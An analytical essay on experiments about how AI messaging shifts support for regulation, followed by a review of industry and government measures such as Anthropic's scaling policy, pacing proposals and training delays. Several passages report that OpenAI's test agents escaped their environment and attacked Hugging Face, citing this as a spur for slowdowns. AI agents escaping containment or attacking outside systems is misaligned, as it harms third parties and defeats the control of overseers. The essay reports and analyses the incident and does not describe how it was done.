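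Researchers could test whether the effect of giving a near or distant date depends on whether the change is described as smooth or uncontrolled. They would need four messages, one for each combination of date and description, and more people than a comparison of two messages requires. Two groups the size of Menon and Zhang's have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the date's effect in the smooth messages and its effect in the uncontrolled ones, researchers would need about 1,200 people per message, or 4,900 in all. They would also need to ask participants whether they believed the message, and question them again some months later.

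## Do reassuring messages lower support for regulation, and do warnings raise it?

Warnings about AI seem to raise support for regulation slightly. Praise for AI may lower it, but the evidence for that is weaker. The optimistic messages researchers tested were mostly about what AI could do for energy, health or education. None promised that advanced AI would arrive smoothly and that others had it under control, so they are only indirect evidence of how such a promise would affect support for regulation.

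### Praise for AI

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could make buildings more efficient and, together with energy policies and low-carbon power, cut their carbon emissions by up to 90%. Two others read that if Google used AI in every search, it would need as much electricity each year as Ireland, and the fifth read neither. Everyone then rated the idea that AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation, on a scale from −100 to +100.

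Support for regulation averaged 41.7 in the control group. It was 4.2 points lower among people who read the positive text and 5.4 points higher among those who read the negative text. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted both directions, so they used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. If the positive text had no effect, a fall this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% limit. The figure for the negative text was 2.7%. The evidence that the positive text lowered support is therefore borderline, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about one. The abstract nevertheless lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages.

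The effects of the two texts clearly differed, by almost ten points, but only a comparison with the control group can show how much of that difference came from reassurance and how much from alarm.

People understood the texts and largely believed them, so inattention doesn't explain the small effects on regulation. When the researchers asked what the text implied about AI and the environment, the average answers were above +70 for the positive text and below −70 for the negative one. People's own view of AI's effect on the environment rose by 20.5 points after the positive text and fell by 29.4 after the negative one. These shifts were about five times as large as the shifts in support for regulation. Many people apparently decided that AI was better for the environment than they had thought and still wanted rules for AI companies.

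The positive text had a much larger effect on support for spending. It raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, probably because the text was about that technology. Reassuring messages may therefore raise support for helping an industry more than they lower support for regulating it.

In another American experiment, from May 2024, some participants read mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article described better medical diagnoses, safer streets, more efficient work and lessons tailored to each child. The other covered the same subjects but stressed dangers such as surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. A control group read only a short definition of AI. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how important it was for the federal government to regulate further development of AI. This question is much closer to AI governance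 than one about environmental rules.

The article on dangers raised readers' ratings of how important regulation was by 0.21 points. It also made them more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. The article on benefits made readers more optimistic about AI's effects on daily life, by 0.40 points, but did not significantly change how important they thought regulation was.

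The comparison with the control group may be biased, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. This left 829 and 877 people in the two article groups and 1,330 in the control group. If the groups started out equal in size, the rule removed roughly a third of the readers, and those who remained may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group. The comparison between the two articles is safer because the same rule applied to both.

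Praise had less effect on support for regulation than warnings did in both experiments, even though support in the environmental experiment had more room to fall than to rise. This is probably because people want rules in case something goes wrong, and a list of AI's benefits doesn't address that concern. Similarly, a new cancer drug may save thousands of lives, but almost everyone would still want it tested first.

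A promise of a smooth transition might lower support for regulation more than praise does, because it addresses what might go wrong. It implies that the changes will come slowly enough for people to correct mistakes and that somebody competent is already doing so, which could make a new law seem unnecessary. But people may not believe the promise, or they may take "managed" to mean that the government should do the managing. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the politician who promised a fair transition increased demand for intervention, though he also predicted job losses.

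### When companies already have rules of their own

Telling people that others have a problem under control may lower their support for regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on environmental policy with voters, activists and government officials. Learning about fairly modest programmes in which companies voluntarily restrained their own behaviour made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter laws. Activists and officials presumably knew more about environmental policy than most voters did, so ignorance alone can't explain the effect.

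Malhotra describes the mechanism in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019). By regulating themselves, companies try to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are solving the problem and that a burdensome law is unnecessary. This can work without deception, because a voluntary programme may solve part of the problem. Wanting less regulation is sensible if the programme solves most of the problem, and a mistake only if people overestimate how much a modest programme achieves.

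The effect depended on how many companies took part. In an earlier version of the paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported the effect only when nearly all companies in an industry had joined. In the published version, they wrote that it was strongest when all had joined. If AI is similar, Meta's decision to delay its model should do little to weaken demand for a law. A commitment by every leading developer, which OpenAI asked for in November 2026, might weaken it considerably, even if the commitment were vague.

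Americans may be harder to reassure about AI. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% said the regulations AI companies propose for their own industry are designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% said mainly to protect the public, and a third did not feel able to judge. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute advocates stricter oversight, but Lundgren and Tallberg also found a general preference for public governance over self-regulation in their seven-country experiment.

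These findings don't rule out the possibility that voluntary rules would weaken demand for law. The polls asked people which kind of rule they preferred, but in the environmental experiments, participants learned that companies had already adopted voluntary rules. Someone may prefer a law and still not think it worth campaigning for once companies have acted.

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the pollsters offered standards as an alternative. This suggests that support for the strictest measure depends on which alternatives seem available. But any reasonable option added to a question attracts some people, and standards are stronger than a promise, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of offering voluntary rules.

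### Warnings of catastrophe

O'Sullivan and other critics argue that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from people AI harms now. Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

Participants saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, except for a control group that saw none. Depending on the group, the headlines were about existential risk (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), present harms, or benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

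The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the expected impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests that the headlines had distracted them from those harms. The third experiment, which was larger, did not find this drop.

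Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold, three or four of these would be significant on average even if the headlines had no effect. They therefore corrected for the number of tests, and the fall in the second experiment then just missed significance. The results don't rule out a small distraction effect, but they give little reason to believe in one. They also come from ordinary readers, who can worry about both kinds of harm, so they may not apply to a legislature that has time for only one AI bill and may have to choose.

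These experiments are more about concern than regulation. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI governance in their second experiment but didn't report the answers in their article. We can't assume that support rose with concern, because in Menon and Zhang's study, forecasts of automation made people more worried without changing their policy preferences.

Campaigners care more about whether a warning makes people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. To find out which messages would do this, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the most and least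 compelling. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last.

This method is good at separating messages that people would all rate as "quite important" if they saw them one at a time, but it only ranks them. There was no control group, so the results can't show whether seeing any of the messages would make people more likely to act than seeing no message at all.

Each theme also had only three messages, a small sample of the ways to talk about it. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, about a therapist chatbot that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average score was zero, meaning people picked the other two as best about as often as worst. Better wording might also raise the score for existential risk, though that theme did poorly in nearly every population group.

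The two studies measured different things, so their findings about warnings of catastrophe can both be true. Hoes and Gilardi compared such warnings with no message and asked what people believed. Trippenbach and colleagues compared them with other warnings and asked which were most compelling. For example, if 10% of people would sign a petition without any message, 12% after a warning about extinction and 16% after a warning about jobs, the extinction warning would raise support, but by less than the jobs warning.

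The studies agree in one respect. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen. It isn't surprising that people are also less likely to write to a politician about a danger they consider less probable.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the paper acknowledges that no direct experimental evidence supports them in the case of AI. It also goes beyond its data in suggesting that a movement built around catastrophic risk could be counterproductive, since a message's low rank isn't evidence that it does harm.

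The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and they want to mobilise the public to demand regulation. Their ranking may still be right, but they were looking for the best way to campaign, so they had no reason to include a reassuring message.

Even the strongest theme, jobs, may not lead to support for regulation. People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought retraining was their own responsibility, and a promise of a gradual transition could strengthen that belief.

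### A real incident and an optimistic script

Events may persuade people more than predictions do. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the release of the 2023 expert statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They rose in August 2025, apparently in response to news coverage of a teenager's suicide in which a chatbot was involved. Search data are volatile, however, and a search doesn't show what someone wants done.

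The research firm Engagious found something similar in two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, described in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial while they listened to scripts, so that researchers could see how they reacted to each sentence.

The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that catastrophe was worth worrying about. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible.

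The incident may well have made the difference, but the focus groups can't establish that. Engagious compared sessions in July with sessions in August, didn't randomly assign people to a script, and had also changed other parts of the script. The August version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which gave people something familiar to compare it with. It also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which AI users hadn't believed about themselves, with an argument that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made listeners more receptive.

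It is also unclear how much the more convincing warning mattered for policy. In July, participants already supported all six measures that Engagious described to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures in its final script include government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general, because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

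Engagious also tested an optimistic script that was closer to how AI companies talk about the future than the text about efficient buildings was. Participants didn't believe many of its large claims about health, longevity, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use, or that it would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

This is weak evidence against the fear that optimistic messages easily calm the public. But Engagious wrote the script as the opposition to a case for safety rules, and someone who believed in it might have written a more persuasive one. Miraculous claims are also easier to doubt than modest reassurances such as OpenAI's prediction that daily life would still feel "surprisingly constant", and the focus groups didn't test anything like that. Engagious doesn't name a sponsor or report the number of participants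 or their dial scores, so its findings are useful mainly as ideas to test properly.

### Experts who barely moved

People who know more about AI might respond more to a good argument, or less because they have heard it before. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The experts rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after a short reading.

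Field randomly assigned each participant one of four readings: a text by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the alignment problem; Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies; Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid, alarming scenario of the near future; or, for comparison, a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Agreement shifted slightly towards concern, but not significantly, and Aschenbrenner's scenario had much the same effect as the *Wired* article. Participants received Russell's text best. Some complained that their reading drew conclusions about the future by extending a line on a graph.

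Field thinks the experts hold one of two settled views, either that AI is a tool people can control or that it will become an agent they can't. That could explain why short texts had so little effect. But the survey was so small that it would have missed almost any realistic effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, which leaves about 22 for each text. A comparison of two groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, roughly eight times the effect of the negative text on support for regulation in the environmental experiment.

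Some views also had limited room to change, since 77% of participants already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted took part, so those who did may have been unusually interested in AI safety. The ERA Fellowship, an AI safety research programme in Cambridge, funded the work. The survey didn't ask whether the readings changed support for regulation.

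### Attention, counterarguments and time

Participants in experiments read messages more attentively than most people do elsewhere. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which tested explanations of AI bias on 7,867 Americans, required survey participants to stay on each message for at least 30 seconds. Brodeur and colleagues paid people 75 cents to complete their survey and excluded the fastest 5%. These rules suit a study of how a text affects people who read it, but they exaggerate the effect it would have in a news feed. If only one person in five read the negative text about electricity, average support for regulation would rise by about one point on the 200-point scale instead of five.

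A survey that tests a single exposure can't measure the effect of years of similar interviews with a company's chief executive, and that effect could be the opposite.

Outside surveys, people also hear opposing arguments. A University of Maryland survey presented arguments for and against a rule that would require companies to tell the government, on request, how they trained AI systems that make decisions. A majority found the argument that the rule would be government overreach convincing, yet 74% supported the rule. Many people can evidently find an argument against regulation convincing and still support it. Since everyone saw both sides, the survey can't show how many would have changed their minds if they had seen only the arguments against the rule.

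Little is known about how long these effects last. Brodeur and colleagues leave the question to future research, and Field didn't follow the experts over time. The best evidence comes from Battiston and colleagues, who found that a politician's statement no longer affected demand for intervention two months later. A reassurance may fade as quickly as a warning, but it could still matter if it comes in the week of a vote.

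### The results side by side

| Study | Message | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI makes buildings more efficient | Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies, −100 to +100 | −4.2, borderline |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI could use as much electricity as a country | The same | +5.4 |
| Mock-news experiment, May 2024 | Article on AI's benefits | Importance of federal regulation, 1 to 7 | No significant change |
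| Mock-news experiment, May 2024 | Article on AI's dangers | The same | +0.21 |
| Malhotra and colleagues | Companies have a voluntary environmental programme | Demand for stricter laws | Lower, mainly when the whole industry joined |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about existential risk | Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, 1 to 5 | +0.25 to +0.28 |
| Hoes and Gilardi | The same headlines | Concern about present harms | No consistent change |
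| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 warnings on six themes | Which are most compelling | Jobs first, existential risk last |
| Engagious | Account of the Hugging Face attack | Whether catastrophe seems plausible | More plausible than in the earlier round |
| Engagious | Optimistic script | Reactions in focus groups | Many claims not believed |
| Field | Four short readings | Experts' views on AI risk | No significant change |

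### The missing experiment

To test the "smooth transition" message itself, researchers would have to give everyone the same facts and vary only how they present them. The facts might be that the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every four months, that companies use AI to help build its successors, and that experts disagree about when it will surpass people. Three groups would then read different endings:

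- **Smooth:** The change is coming step by step, and companies and governments are managing it.
- **Turbulent:** The change is coming in bursts, and companies and governments are struggling to keep up.
- **A choice:** Whether the change comes, and how fast, depends on decisions that people have yet to make.

A fourth group would read only the facts, and a fifth would read about an unrelated subject. Comparing each ending with the facts alone would show what that ending adds, and comparing the facts alone with the unrelated text would show whether the facts change opinions by themselves.

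If the smooth ending lowered support for regulation, a second experiment would have to test "step by step" and "managing it" separately, because the first phrase is about speed and the second is about control. It should also vary who is described as managing the change, companies or the government. People who hear that companies are managing it may want the government to step in, while people who hear that the government is managing it may think it has already stepped in.

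The ending about choice would test O'Sullivan's argument that a sense of inevitability stops people from asking whether anyone should build AGI. If that ending raised support for limits as much as the turbulent ending did, without raising worry, people would seem to have withheld support more out of resignation than from a lack of fear.

People who hold each view should write the endings, so that none is a caricature. The researchers could also tell half of each group that an AI company wrote the text. Brodeur and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether a message came from a scientist or a journalist. But many people suspect AI companies of acting in their own interest, so a reassurance from one might fail or backfire.

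Participants should then say when they expect AGI, how worried they are and whether they think anyone is in control. They should also rate specific measures, such as independent tests before release, licences for the largest models and an international body with the power to slow development. The researchers should make them choose between these measures and other things they want, and give them a chance to write to their representative.

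The study would need more than 12,000 participants. The positive text about buildings lowered support for regulation by roughly 0.08 standard deviations, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small would require about 2,450 people in each group. If only a quarter of them answered again two months later, the follow-up could reliably detect only effects at least twice as large. Finding out whether a small effect lasts would take either about 49,000 participants at the start or enough money to persuade most of the original 12,000 to come back.

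## Have those who speak of a transition prepared for one?

They have to some extent, mostly since the summer of 2026. Leading AI companies have delayed models and let outsiders examine their work, but they did nearly all of this voluntarily and could stop at any time. Governments have written some binding rules, though the outside audits that Illinois will require don't begin until 2028.

Altman and Pachocki wrote in June 2026 that society made cars broadly beneficial by building seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences, crash tests and roads around them. That is a useful standard for judging preparations for AI. Most of those measures came decades after the first cars, but cars didn't help engineers design better cars ever faster. If AI improves as quickly as its developers expect, safeguards that come decades late will be of little use. It therefore matters whether each measure has only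 been promised, has been adopted, or can be enforced by someone outside the company. A company can withdraw a promise. Adopting a measure changes what the company does, but it can still abandon the measure unless someone else can enforce it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to have one of the clearest promises to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic first made this commitment in September 2023.

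In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the second list unilaterally, because if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

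It still promises to delay in two cases, both of which concern highly capable models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of a top research team:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
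- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic loses least by waiting in these cases. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay if it is in a close race with one careless competitor.

Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, that the change was smaller than it looked. Since 2024 the old policy had contained a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also kept all the protections it already had. The old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive measures or a pause.

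Williams and Freund still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have caused a scandal, whereas Anthropic could now call the risk unacceptable in a published report, release the model anyway and attract much less attention. On balance, they would rather a company be honest about what it will do than make a promise it won't keep. That seems right for this promise, which they had never expected Anthropic to honour, but it is discouraging for voluntary promises in general.

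Anthropic may soon have to apply the new policy. One of its thresholds is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR estimates that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace in a year, but the estimate is uncertain and uses a different baseline, so it doesn't show that the company has crossed this threshold. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. Crossing the threshold would commit Anthropic to ambitious security research and closer monitoring of its own work, but it would commit the company to a delay in only one of the two cases above.

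### From adapting to pacing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later paused some of its training, including the training of its most capable models in September. That month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." In January he had called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable".

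The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the co-founder changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what badly aligned agents might do. He thought more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

The earlier message was that people would have to keep up with the technology under iterative deployment. Pacing instead requires developers to hold the technology back until safety work has caught up. It also has to start earlier than a release schedule, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor long before the public sees either.

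The two approaches also differ on how developers learn. OpenAI argued in 2023 that developers have to release systems to find out what goes wrong. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If he is right, safety researchers already have plenty to study, and faster releases mostly give them less time to study it.

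Pacing would slow development without halting it, and Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast". OpenAI's 2023 plan had also included slowing down at critical junctures. Amodei kept the language of transition but now used it to argue for going more slowly. In November he described the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", in which developers must slow down enough "to navigate it safely", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

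Amodei's September plan had three steps. AI companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed only to the first, which lets others check what the company does but doesn't slow it down. The second needed the US government to exempt competitors from antitrust law so that they could discuss their pace. The third included a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, which Amodei compared to the treaties that capped nuclear missiles and thought barely possible.

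None of the replies from Altman, Elon Musk and Zuckerberg set a limit on anyone's pace of development. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said of the evaluators, "we will do the same", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown, although Meta had delayed its own model Muse.

Employees went further than some of their employers. thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 people who work at leading AI companies signed a letter about pacing, which OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed. As his title puts it, the letter calls for "being able to" pace the frontier. Companies can support having that ability without wanting to slow down yet, which probably made the letter easier for competitors to endorse. But many of the signatories would have to carry out any slowdown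 themselves, so their support is worth more than support from the same number of outsiders.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January at the earliest and had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which suggests that the delay was useful, but also that Anthropic had been building very powerful models on systems with many security flaws. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving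 more than 100 others, though smaller research projects continued.

Anthropic didn't say its policy required any of this. In April it had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026), and nine months after dropping its pledge it delayed a model. Anthropic therefore didn't need the pledge to delay a model, but without the pledge it can also decide for itself when the delay ends.

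The company will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research to make the next generation more capable. It may use the model for safety research in the meantime if it judges the model safe for internal use. Amodei wants a law that would set this wait at 60 to 90 days.

Such a wait matters most when progress is fastest, because it doesn't shrink as research speeds up. With 14 days between generations, AI could help build at most 26 generations a year, however capable it became. With 60 to 90 days, it could help build at most four to six. In the invented case at the beginning, each gain halves the time to the next, and the last five of ten gains take about three weeks. If each gain required a new model and developers had to wait 14 days before using it, those five would take about three months. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would take roughly 11 to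 16 months, which is long enough for some legislatures to pass a law.

At today's pace, the 14-day wait has much less effect. If a new generation takes six months, the wait adds about 8%, and staff can keep working with the previous model in the meantime. The rule also binds only Anthropic, which calls it a trial. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

The promise to admit evaluators has had mixed results. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, but thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, because both have trade secrets to protect. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace came from a separate study that began earlier. Most of the acceleration it measured happened before Amodei called for a slowdown, so it isn't evidence that he broke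 his word. Another measurement in late 2027 would be a fairer test.

Critics see a wider gap between what Anthropic says and what it does. In October Nathan Calvin published a list of examples, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and the end of the pause pledge. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying the model Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and supporting a California safety law. Both lists seem fair to me, since a company can give up a good deal of money for safety and still be accelerating AI development.

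According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI also released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, in the same period that it published data on how its training had improved and asked competitors to do the same. The releases don't contradict Altman's support for pacing, since pacing permits progress. But almost any speed is compatible with pacing until someone sets a number, and Anthropic's 14 days is one of the few numbers a company has adopted.

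### Washington and the states

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. In the United States, institutional slowness is only part of the problem. President Trump has also refused to slow AI development, and ETV Bharat reports that his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

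The White House accord on superintelligence of September 2026 fits that approach. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but no legal penalty. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's comment after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place", which is hard to reconcile with a plea to slow down. By the end of November, Amodei was writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

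He proposed instead that Congress require risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. The authorities could block a company from training, using or releasing a model that failed. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Both ideas were still proposals at the end of November.

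Federal officials can apparently act without such a law. At a UN press briefing in early July, an Al Jazeera reporter said the US government had taken away two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, and reinstated them the night before. The reporter didn't say under what authority it acted. An improvised order may stop a dangerous release, but it gives developers no standard to meet beforehand, and the public can't tell whether the government will do the same next time.

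States have done more to write rules in advance. Illinois has adopted its audit law, but nobody will know how well the audits work before 2028. California already requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report on catastrophic risk, and New York has passed a similar law. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework to comply with such rules, and that it contains nothing binding about how the company uses models internally. A company's legal duties can therefore be lighter than its voluntary promises, which a state cannot enforce.

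A federal law could also weaken what the states have done. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in the autumn would have overridden significant parts of state law, and thezvi wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. In his November essay, however, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules.

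### The EU and the UN

The European Union has the strongest standing powers of any government discussed here. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a code of practice sets out what their developers should do about safety and security. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to enforce these duties with fines. The Commission can influence what companies sell in Europe more easily than what they do with an unreleased model in California, and pacing matters most before release.

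The UN has mostly produced information. The experts who reported to the former presidents of the General Assembly in 2025 wanted a special session on AGI. In May 2026 Glenn still listed that session as something for member states to request. He also listed a draft treaty, a draft resolution to study an AGI agency, and a plan for parliamentarians to write model licensing laws.

The UN did set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to meet for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Secretary-General traced the panel to the Pact for the Future, which countries adopted in September 2024, several months before the experts reported, so the panel did not originate with their report. An international body can work quickly when its task is to describe, as the panel's 40 members did when they wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half.

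At the July briefing, recorded in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, a reporter asked why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise its work, and his co-chair Maria Ressa said governments would do the prescribing in Geneva. This division of labour is sensible, but it means the UN's most authoritative work on AI contains no plan. Bengio also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but the evidence lags behind the technology, as with the report's own figures, which stopped in May.

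The table sorts these measures by how far they had got by early December 2026.

| Who | Promised or proposed | In place | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delay in two cases, full access for evaluators | Postponed training, 14-day wait, METR assessment | The company itself |
| OpenAI | Pacing, full access for evaluators | Some access, pauses in training | The company itself |
| Meta | Its own pace | Delay of Muse | The company itself |
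| US federal government | Bills in Congress | Voluntary accord | Nobody, in the case of the accord |
| Illinois | Audits from 2028 | Frontier AI law | The state |
| European Union | Further guidance as models change | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | European Commission |
| United Nations | Special session on AGI | Scientific panel, Global Dialogue | Nobody |

### Officials who felt unprepared

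Rules also need officials who understand them. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. They found that 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. They also found that 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to learn.

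Support for regulation grew much faster than anyone could have trained these officials, because learning to judge a safety test takes far longer than deciding that somebody should regulate AI. The share of people who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% in a year, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

These surveys are dated, because the officials answered before AI agents could do much damage and many have presumably used AI since. The officials also rated their own knowledge, which isn't the same as being able to apply it, and the surveys left out the state and federal officials who would supervise AI companies. More recently, Bengio told the July briefing that there were still significant gaps in the means to evaluate, secure and govern AI systems. He was describing institutions and scientific methods in general, so his remark can't show whether local officials feel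 better prepared than they did in 2023.

### What the messages can explain

The same surveys show why the order of events is weak evidence of cause. OpenAI published its case for a gradual transition in February 2023, between the two waves, and support for regulation then rose by 18 points. ChatGPT had also appeared between the waves, so few people would conclude that the essay caused the rise. People make the same kind of inference when they blame soothing essays for a legislature's failure to act.

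Too much else changed in 2026 for a simple before-and-after comparison. AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Anthropic prepared to sell shares, and Americans voted in midterm elections. The AI industry had also been funding political groups since at least 2025, though their influence is uncertain. In Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, Shakeel Hashim argued that there was little evidence a similar group from the cryptocurrency industry had swung elections, and noted that supporters of overriding state AI laws couldn't get even 50 votes in the Senate.

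Legislators in Illinois and in Congress could read the same essays by Altman and Amodei, but only Illinois passed an audit law, so the essays alone can't explain the difference. They could still have mattered more in Washington, where companies have more lobbyists to repeat the essays' arguments and the president already agreed that development should continue.

The best-documented case of a message having an influence involves a company, Anthropic. In the document that removed its promise to pause, Anthropic gave as its reason the argument that others would carry on. Competition may have mattered more than the argument, and the change also suited a company that needed to keep up. But a belief about what competitors would do was at least part of the official case for preparing less, even though, by Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had not happened.

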